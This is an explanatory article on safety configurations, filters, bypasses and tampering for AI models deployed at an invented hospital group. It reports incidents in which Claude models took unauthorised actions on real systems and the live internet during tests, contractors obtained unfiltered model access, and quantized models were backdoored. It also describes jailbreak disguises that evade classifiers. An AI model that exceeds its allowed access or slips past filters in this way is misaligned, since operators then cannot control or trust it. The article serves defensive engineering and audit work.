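# Enforcing safety configurations and authorised bypasses on hosts that run AI models

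## What the safety layers of a deployed model are and who controls them

A safety configuration is the full set of versions, thresholds, instructions and permissions that determines how the protections around a deployed AI model behave. The operator, which is the organisation that deploys the model and is responsible for its settings, chooses some of these settings and accepts others as its supplier delivers them. Enforcement means making the approved settings apply every time someone uses the model. Operators also need a lawful way to bypass protections, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some legitimate ones. An authorised bypass is an approved, limited suspension or weakening of a protection.

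A model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, together with the code that runs them. In a process called inference, a computer passes a user's text through the weights and produces a reply piece by piece. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a model that gave a harmful answer yesterday can give it again today unless someone replaces the weights or changes the system around them. A safety layer is any part of that system, including the weights, that refuses requests or filters, restricts or monitors what the model does in use. A guardrail is a safety layer outside the weights, usually a filter on what goes in or comes out.

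Larkmoor Hospitals is an invented company used here as an example. It runs six hospitals and gives clinical staff an AI assistant that answers questions about treatment protocols, drafts letters and looks up patient records. An application team builds the assistant and changes it most weeks. A separate security team is responsible for its safety configuration.

### The path of one request

A nurse in an emergency department types that a patient has deliberately taken thirty paracetamol tablets. She asks which blood tests the hospital's protocol requires and whether the laboratory has returned any results. This is routine work for her, but her message mentions self-harm and answering it requires the patient's data.

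The assistant puts its system instructions in front of the message before it reaches the model. The application team writes this standing text, which covers whom the model serves, which sources it should use and which topics it should avoid. A careless edit is hard to notice. If someone deletes the line that ties clinical answers to Larkmoor's own protocols, the model falls back on what it learned in training, and the screen looks the same as before. Formatting also affects which text is checked. In the Azure OpenAI Service, as Microsoft's *Content filtering* described it in October 2024, the check for hostile instructions hidden inside a document covered only text that the application had marked as a document. The check would have skipped a referral letter that a developer pasted in without those marks.

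The next layer is the input filter, a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories). Microsoft's version scores each message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. The customer sets a threshold for each category, separately for prompts and replies. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, the default for the GPT models blocks medium and high severity and lets low severity pass. If the classifier rates the nurse's message as medium for self-harm, the assistant receives an error code and she gets no answer. Elhanafy (2025), a developer on Microsoft's public question forum, reported that an agent built to detect self-harm sometimes ignored its instructions or stopped before it had finished, even with the filter at its lowest level of blocking. This is one user's complaint, not a measurement, but a hospital should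 expect similar problems.

The threshold names can also cause mistakes. "Low" is the strictest setting because it flags everything of low severity or higher. But Microsoft labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive" in its overview of guardrails for Foundry, its platform for running AI models. An administrator at Larkmoor who trusted those labels and chose High for extra protection would let low- and medium-severity content through.

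Input that passes the filter reaches the model, which may still refuse because of its training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its training methods include human feedback and a constitution, which is a written set of principles. Larkmoor cannot adjust a threshold for these trained refusals, but it can reword its instructions or call a different model version. It is easy to call the wrong version, because applications in Foundry address a model by its deployment name. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that customers may choose that name freely, so a deployment named "ward-assistant" could run any version.

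To find the laboratory results, the model proposes a tool call, a structured request that the assistant's software then carries out. Tool permissions determine what the request can do. An account with read access can fetch the results, and one with write access could also alter the record. For agents, systems in which a model acts through tools, Microsoft offers two extra filter checkpoints, one on the call and one on what the tool sends back. Both were still in preview in mid-2026. However, a guardrail on the agent completely replaces the guardrail on the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail checks for violent content in the user's message and the final reply but has no control for tools, so nothing that passes to or from the tool is scanned. Larkmoor's application team could leave the same gap by attaching a new guardrail to the assistant, without changing the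 one that the security team approved for the model.

The finished answer then goes through the output filter. Many assistants show text as the model produces it, and when Microsoft's service does this, it keeps sending segments until the classifier flags one, so the nurse may read half an answer before it stops. A filter failure is harder to notice. In the October 2024 description, a request still completed if the filter was down or too slow, and the only sign was an error message in the data returned to the application. This is called failing open, while blocking requests when the guardrail breaks is called failing closed. An emergency department might well prefer an unfiltered answer to none, but nobody at Larkmoor will know which answers went out unfiltered unless the application team writes code to check for the error message.

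The last layer works after the nurse has her reply. Slower monitors review stored exchanges, too late to stop that reply. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out that they can do more thorough work because they need not keep pace with a live conversation. Anthropic's page tracking its safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for such a monitor, in which a small model that uses little compute scans everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more capable one. These monitors depend on logs, and Anthropic recommends that its Foundry customers keep at least a rolling thirty days of them. Larkmoor's logs would hold patient data, which is a reason to keep them only briefly, but if it keeps none, it will have nothing to examine after an incident.

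### Three ways to run the model

Larkmoor could call the model through the provider's API, the interface by which one program uses another over a network. The weights and the provider's filters would then stay on the provider's machines. Since launching Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has run classifiers on that model's inputs and outputs to block a narrow range of information, at first only on biological weapons. Larkmoor could not adjust these classifiers, although Anthropic exempts some organisations that it has vetted. They would not catch a wrong dose or a letter sent to the wrong address, so the hospital would need its own guardrails for those. They might also block a Larkmoor pharmacologist's legitimate research by mistake. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and warns that people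 who mean harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

On a cloud platform, a customer's control over the safety filters depends on which model it picks. For OpenAI's models on Azure, every customer can adjust the filter thresholds but needs approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. In late 2025 Microsoft accepted applications for full control only from "managed customers" and was not adding new customers to that group. For certain other models in the catalogue, Microsoft lets the customer disable content filtering at deployment or later. Microsoft's default protections don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. This is a point for Larkmoor to check before it lets doctors dictate notes.

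Claude on Foundry adds Anthropic to the chain. Anthropic runs the inference whether the customer chooses Azure's machines or Anthropic's, and its safety systems can flag content for Anthropic to review. Microsoft describes its guardrail system as covering models that Azure sells. Larkmoor would pay for Claude through the Azure Marketplace, so it should test whether those guardrails apply before relying on them. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure even under the Azure-hosted option, and quoted a practitioner whose client, a Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Foundry because of the data arrangements. Anthropic's documentation now describes a narrower transfer for Azure-hosted deployments, in which flagged prompts and replies stay in storage on Azure while data without conversation text, such as classifier scores, goes to Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic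 may still review a flagged conversation from a ward.

Within the hospital group, only staff with Microsoft's Foundry Account Owner role, or a higher one, can configure guardrails. Microsoft also lets a customer use guardrail policies to require minimum controls for every model deployment in a subscription, the account that groups the customer's cloud resources. Larkmoor's security team can therefore set these minimums and keep the owner role to itself. If it gives developers that role to save time, they can rewrite the guardrails that the security team thinks it controls.

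Larkmoor's third option is to download open weights, which some developers publish, and run them on its own servers. Patient data then stays in-house, but Larkmoor has to do the work of running the model itself. Trained refusals come with the weights, but filters, tool limits and monitoring exist only if Larkmoor installs them, and the developer has no technical way to tell whether it has. Anyone who can write to the file that holds the weights can also change the refusals, by training the model further or swapping in a version that refuses less.

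The table shows who can change each layer under Larkmoor's intended division of labour. "Provider" covers both the company that supplies the model and the one that runs the cloud service.

| Layer | Provider's own API | Cloud platform | Open weights on own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Application team | Application team | Application team |
| Input and output filters | Provider; security team for any that Larkmoor adds | Security team, within the provider's limits | Security team |
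| Trained refusals | Provider | Provider | Security team, by retraining or replacing the weights |
| Tool permissions | Application team, within the security team's limits | Application team, within the security team's limits | Application team, within the security team's limits |
| Later monitoring | Provider and security team, each for its own logs | Provider and security team, each for its own logs | Security team |
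| The message itself | End user | End user | End user |

End users control only what they type or attach, but some can use that to jailbreak a model, which means prompting it to disregard its constraints. A jailbreak can defeat several safety layers at once without changing any of the security team's settings.

### Approved settings, bypasses, gaps and tampering

Suppose an auditor at Larkmoor finds that one deployment has its self-harm filter set to the loosest threshold, while all the others use the default. The settings page shows the value but not the reason for it.

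The security team may have approved the looser threshold after testing the assistant for the poisons unit and finding that the default blocked too many clinical questions. The threshold is then part of the unit's baseline, the safety configuration formally approved for a given use, even if it looks weak beside the others. Or the baseline may still require the default, and someone with authority may have loosened the filter for one week and one project. That is an authorised bypass, and it should end on a known date. If a developer copied a test deployment into service with its test settings and nobody had decided to keep them, Larkmoor has an accidental gap. Tampering is a deliberate change without authority, whether by an intruder or by a colleague rushing to meet a deadline.

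A single incident can involve both an authorised bypass and an accidental gap. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, which was an authorised bypass. They reached the internet through an accidental gap, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Anthropic later said that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. A few days after the disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. In that case the testers had left the safeguards off and deliberately opened the internet connection. Approving a bypass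 makes someone responsible for it but does not reduce the danger.

A much longer gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their replies. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The cause was a flag that had a legitimate purpose but was meant for internal use only, and it had spread to contractor traffic. The flag switched off logging as well as blocking, which removed the records that might have revealed the gap.

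Anthropic then ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring about harm, though it depends on one model having picked the right transcripts out of a very large number. There is less reassurance about the controls, and Anthropic itself concluded that other gaps of this sort had become more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's disclosure, thezvi (2026) writes that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would give good odds that they had gone around them without a jailbreak.

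The same platforms had a second failure, which is a borderline case of tampering. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential that lets a program call a model, and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, which was running without biological classifiers that block. The contractors acted deliberately and without permission, but The Next Web describes no change by them to any safety setting. The protection was already missing on the path they found. In a case like this, Larkmoor would have to revoke the key and close the path, and restoring the approved settings would do neither. For the loose threshold on Larkmoor's own deployment, the auditor should first check the approvals on file. If none covers the change, the logs of who made it and when are the best evidence of whether someone copied a test setting or acted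 deliberately. Until someone has read them, Larkmoor has reason to treat the case as possible tampering.

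## Why approving a model is not like approving installed software

An auditor who suspects tampering with an ordinary program can compare the installed file with the approved one. Suppose Larkmoor's pharmacy uses a small program to calculate children's doses. The program multiplies body weight by a fixed amount per kilogram, caps the dose at a maximum and rejects a weight of zero. Before approving it, a pharmacist and a programmer read these rules and test values on either side of each limit. The security team then records a cryptographic hash of the file.

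A hash is a short string that depends on every bit of a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters whether the file holds a page of text or a hundred gigabytes. Changing one bit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the copy on a ward computer produces the recorded hash, it is the file the pharmacist reviewed, and it contains the rules she read.

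The check identifies weights equally well. If Larkmoor downloads an open model and the hash matches the developer's, the hospital has ruled out a damaged download or a swapped file. A digital signature can add evidence of who issued it. But nobody at Larkmoor or at the developer has read the weights as the pharmacist read the dosing rules. A model may hold eight billion numbers, and none of them is an instruction to refuse requests for poisons. People learn how a model refuses mainly by trying prompts on it. A matching hash therefore lets Larkmoor apply somebody's test results to its own copy, but those tests may have missed something.

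Those results also depend on how the model was run during the tests. New system instructions, sampling settings or serving software can change its answers while the hash of the weights stays the same. Larkmoor can at least detect further training or compression, because both produce a new file with a new hash.

### Further training

Larkmoor might train an open model further on its own clinic letters, which is known as fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples contained nothing harmful. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in 16 combinations of model and training data, using four models of three to eight billion weights and up to five kinds of harmless data. After one pass through the data, the average refusal rate over seven benchmarks had fallen in 15 of the 16 combinations.

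The size of the fall in refusals was hard to predict. Training on maths problems lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Training on computer code lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by only 0.3 points, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 78.1% to 13.6%.

Seth and colleagues also built a clinical assistant by training Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its score on a medical exam benchmark fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but its refusals on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that tested only medical accuracy would probably have approved it. The best of three repair methods took 4.3 seconds and raised refusals to 72.0%. A different repair, applied at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, so a repaired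 model needs testing again. The comparisons across models and data come from single runs, and Lexsi Labs, the company behind the work, offers commercial licences for its repair tool.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, give reasons to distrust numbers like these. They trained four models on five datasets for five passes each and asked 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally rose in the first two passes and then fell back. By the end, only the smallest model was worse on average than at the start. Seth and colleagues stopped after one pass, so they may have measured harmful answers near their peak. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that models trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to a safety question with a single letter, and that the automated judge marked many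 of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the benchmark. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, a similar collection. All this makes it hard to say how much damage fine-tuning does in general, but it doesn't give Larkmoor a reason to skip the test on its own model.

The hospital also cannot assume that a model is safe because it is sold as medical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

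### Compression

Larkmoor may also want a smaller copy that fits on cheaper machines. Quantization produces one by storing each weight at lower numerical precision. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Such copies usually write nearly as well as the original, but that doesn't show that they refuse harmful requests as reliably.

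*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) checked this on 51 pairings of model and format, covering six models with at most about seven billion weights. In ten of them, text quality held roughly steady or improved while refusals fell by 11 to 68 points. The worst case was Llama 3.2 1B in the 4-bit GPTQ format, where refusals fell by 68 points and the quality score rose by 8. Kadadekar relied on AI judges throughout, but when a second judge relabelled 11,470 answers, none of the ten cases changed category.

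Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, registered the main tests in advance and compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and its copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Kadadekar had found that the same Llama model refused about 21 to 23 percentage points less often in two other 4-bit formats, on different prompts.

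Kaya then tested whether random changes to the weights, as large as the rounding error, would have the same effect. These changes moved refusals by several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero, so the particular pattern of rounding mattered. One popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, produced no significant shift in either model Kaya tested it on. Kadadekar also saw refusals move by less than three points with this format, though one of the six copies still failed the overall safety review. Larkmoor therefore can't infer much about refusals from a "4-bit" label on a download page.

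An attacker could exploit the same step. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues showing that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once a user compresses it. Larkmoor could test the original, match its hash and still deploy a harmful copy.

### Instructions and sampling settings

Part of Kaya's experiment suggests how much added text, such as system instructions, can matter when the weights stay fixed. Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with a set of harmful requests when it started its own replies. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant reply, an automated judge found harmful content in 18.0% of cases. Kaya chose those openings to test how easily refusal gives way, so the figure does not predict the effect of an ordinary edit to Larkmoor's instructions. Kaya also held constant the date that Llama's standard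 template puts into each prompt, a detail few operators would think to record.

A setting in the request can also affect safety. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared safety with this mode on and off, using the same weights, and warns that a released model's safety can change with the mode. Its audit took one response per prompt, which is weak evidence about any single prompt.

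An approved model can still answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, because its replies are sampled. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models at four temperatures, five times each, and collected 70,080 replies. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received different verdicts on different runs, such as a refusal on one and full compliance on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the overall verdict on its prompt 92.5% of the time.

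Higher temperatures made verdicts less stable but didn't make the models comply more on average. Compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, and Larsen suspects that some of those replies were too incoherent to help anyone. Stability also varied with the subject of the request. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable by Larsen's measure, compared with 89% of the 112 prompts about copyright. The self-harm result is mildly encouraging for Larkmoor, though 15 prompts are very few.

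Even with the temperature set to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, between 5% and 12% of prompts changed verdict between runs. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models without random sampling and got identical text every time. The two studies used different models and serving software, so a setting that gives repeatable answers on one installation may not do so on another.

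### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes failures in the software that serves Claude. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. The investigation found three faults that overlapped in time.

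The earliest problem began on 5 August, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for requests of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its machines made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Once a person's request had reached a wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service the misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but it didn't reach every platform until the 18th.

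On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up processing occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

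The remaining fault had a longer history. Claude's software calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps in 32 bits. This mismatch could change which token ranked as most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it deployed code meant to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the outcome for the same prompt could change from one request to the next, or when debugging tools were turned on.

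Anthropic confirmed this last fault on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It added Opus 3 to its list of affected models only on 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The company never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, and later replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

The postmortem gives traffic shares only for the misrouted requests. An earlier status notice, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) on 9 September, referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests over almost a month. That can be true as an average, but a customer reading it would not have guessed that nearly a third of Claude Code users had received a misrouted reply.

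Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures, and released them to small groups first. The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously in production.

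Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure alone, so a hash check on the weights would presumably have passed throughout. The postmortem describes worse answers and mentions no change in refusals. However, Kaya cites evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so a fault that sometimes drops the most probable token could drop the one that begins a refusal. A hospital using the API could have detected these faults only through the answers its staff received.

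### Training safeguards to survive modification

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's refusals harder to remove, commonly by simulating an attacker's modifications while the model is learning to refuse. If it worked, Larkmoor could fine-tune a model with much less worry about losing its refusals, and a stolen copy would be less dangerous.

Efforts to make open models resist tampering have not worked well so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had added defences. For each model and method, they tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method.

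The defences helped a little against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 and a version hardened with CRL averaged 0.26, but after malicious tampering both averaged 0.85. Another method, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12 but badly damaged the model before any tampering. Its knowledge score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that gap was due to answers in the wrong format, but much of it was due to wrong answers, and a hospital could hardly accept such a loss.

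Keeping the worst of 40 attempts is a severe standard that suits a determined attacker better than a careless colleague. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned two of the defences against it. One, Booster, cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full attack, no version of either defence got the score below 0.82. Hardening may therefore help somewhat if a few bad records slip into Larkmoor's training data, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the model's refusals.

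*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an attacker may not need to retrain the model. Attacks without training succeeded in 16% to 96% of attempts against TAR and a second method, SEAM, depending on the model and the benchmark. The paper concludes that these defences do not remove the harmful knowledge the model acquired in its original training. It also reports that including one of these attacks in the safety training made such attacks less successful.

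Developers could instead filter dangerous material out of the initial training data, which would leave an attacker less to recover. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusal, so their results don't show whether filtering lasts better. There is some reason for caution from attempts to remove knowledge after training. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a study in which compressed models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had tried to make them forget.

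Filtering before training avoids that problem because the model never learned the material. But a model can still use dangerous information that a user pastes in or a tool retrieves. Filtering also makes models less useful in medicine. A model that had never read about poisons, for example, would be little help to Larkmoor's poisons unit.

### What a clean test result establishes

Larkmoor therefore has to rely on testing. Suppose the security team draws 300 requests at random from the kind that the assistant should refuse, runs each one once and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% rate, 5,000 such requests a year would still produce about 50 failures.

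This limit is approximately three divided by the number of clean trials, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one prompt 300 times reveals little about any other prompt. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. In one set of replies, Kaya's automated judge flagged 21.1% as harmful, while Kaya's own labelling found harm in 38.3%. Most of the disagreement was over replies that had been cut short. If a judge misses half of all failures, 300 clean verdicts only support an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate.

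Attackers keep the prompts that work and adjust them, so they succeed more often than they would by picking prompts at random. Even with random prompts and a 1% failure rate, someone who made 200 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success. An assistant could fail on one ordinary request in 10,000 and still fail nearly every time on a prompt that someone had spent a week perfecting. Larkmoor should also have skilled people try to break the assistant, but if they fail, Larkmoor can't use that result to calculate a limit on what the next attacker will achieve.

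### Software controls that carry over

Several controls from ordinary software work on a model even though nobody can read its rules. Anthropic's listed protections for Claude's weights include change management, control over the software on company computers, and two-party authorisation, which prevents one person from completing a sensitive action alone. Anthropic adopted these measures to prevent theft, but they would also make it harder for someone at Larkmoor to replace a model unnoticed.

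Change management has to cover more for a model than for the dosing program. Larkmoor should require approval and a new safety test for any change to the compression format, system instruction, temperature or serving software. When a provider controls some of these, the hospital can call a fixed model version and repeat a set of test prompts in production, but it cannot stop the provider from changing the rest.

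Software teams already compare a new version with the old one on the same tests. For models, they also need to measure how often results differ by chance. Kaya ran each prompt through the original, the 4-bit copy and an 8-bit copy almost identical to the original. The 8-bit copy received a different verdict than the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, although its overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. Without the 8-bit copy for comparison, Larkmoor's testers might see a few changed answers and reject a good update.

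It also helps to keep the previous version ready to restore. Anthropic reversed its sampling change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the bug there, and Larkmoor could do the same with a model that starts giving strange answers. If the weights on a server do not match the approved hash, Larkmoor should still take them out of service, even if their answers look fine, because it tested a different file.

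## Writing, testing and approving a safety configuration

Larkmoor needs a baseline that records the right file and every other setting used in the tests, so that it can recognise the wrong file on a server. The baseline should be exact enough for an engineer who has never seen the assistant to rebuild it with the same filters, limits and instructions. The table shows a shortened baseline for the ward assistant, assuming Larkmoor runs an open model on its own servers.

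| Item | Ward assistant, baseline version 14 |
|---|---|
| Model | Release 2.1, 8-bit copy; hash of each weight file; serving software version; temperature 0.2 |
| System instructions | Revision 31, with its hash |
| Filters | Input and output filters, version 5.3, tested with model release 2.1 |
| Thresholds | Block medium and high severity in all four categories; let low severity pass |
| Languages | English only; the assistant asks users of other languages to write in English |
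| Tools | Search protocols and read laboratory results; no tool can write to a patient's record |
| If a filter fails | Withhold the answer, show a link to the written protocol, alert the engineer on call |
| Logging | Baseline version, filter scores and verdict for every request; full text for 30 days |
| Approval | Names of proposer and reviewer, date, test results |

The threshold row describes what the filter blocks and leaves out the supplier's confusing labels. The language row is needed because a filter may block a request in English but miss the same request in Polish. Some staff will find the language limit annoying, and Larkmoor can lift it for each language it tests. The baseline also needs a rule for which setting applies when a ward's local configuration conflicts with the baseline.

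If Larkmoor used a provider's API instead, it would have no hash to record and might not know which version of the provider's filters was running. It should then write "unknown" in that row, so that a reviewer can see which parts of the system might change without notice.

### How a classifier learns what to block

"Version 5.3" in the filter row refers to a trained model with its own error rates. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented way to build one, which begins with a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes explaining household chemicals and naming common medications.

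A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other software translates and rewords these examples or wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same request in many forms. Another model invents new attacks. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and train the classifier, itself a language model, on the whole collection to tell harmful text from harmless. They found the permitted list essential for limiting wrongful refusals. A hospital training its own filter would especially want that list to include the treatment of overdoses.

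The input classifier assesses the whole prompt, while the output classifier has to assess a reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply once an estimate passes the threshold. If the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates run 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the reply ends at the second token, regardless of the later drop to 0.3. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually shifted the training from scoring each estimate separately to scoring the highest estimate so far.

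They tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false refusals. One limit was a rise of half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

The first system was very hard to break. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and none got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and that refusal rate would make it useless on a hospital ward.

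An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts kept out of its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the same method to a wider range of weapons, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%. A filter's average error rate therefore depends heavily on its scope, and a hospital pharmacist should expect a higher rate than the average user.

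In a later public challenge, 339 people got past a set of these classifiers on the first of eight chemical weapons questions. Only four got past them on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that the classifiers it deploys may be easier to break, because they are smaller and have a lower target for false refusals. A test result may not hold for a different filter version or threshold, so Larkmoor has reason to record both with each result.

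One apparent success against the first system came from an error in the surrounding software, not from the classifier's judgement. The error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Larkmoor's tests should therefore check that the text stops once the classifier flags a reply.

### The 2026 successor

The older design is weak because each classifier checks only one side of the conversation. An attacker can scatter a forbidden question across several functions in a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, which may get it past the input classifier. The attacker can also tell the model to call dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", so that the reply looks harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also measured how much such disguises degrade the model's answers. On a test of difficult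 science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between those two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the score less.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute to run. To reduce that, they put a smaller classifier in front, which checked all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the larger one.

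In the final system, a linear probe checks every exchange first. It takes numbers that the protected model has already calculated while writing its reply, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. For one openly available model, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides those cases.

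The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Cost of the classifiers (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
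| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large, but the evidence on security is weaker because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The testing rounds also used different protected models and partly different questions and payments. No one in the final round found a method that worked on all eight questions in about 1,736 hours of trying. But experts outside the reward programme had found such methods against the two-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

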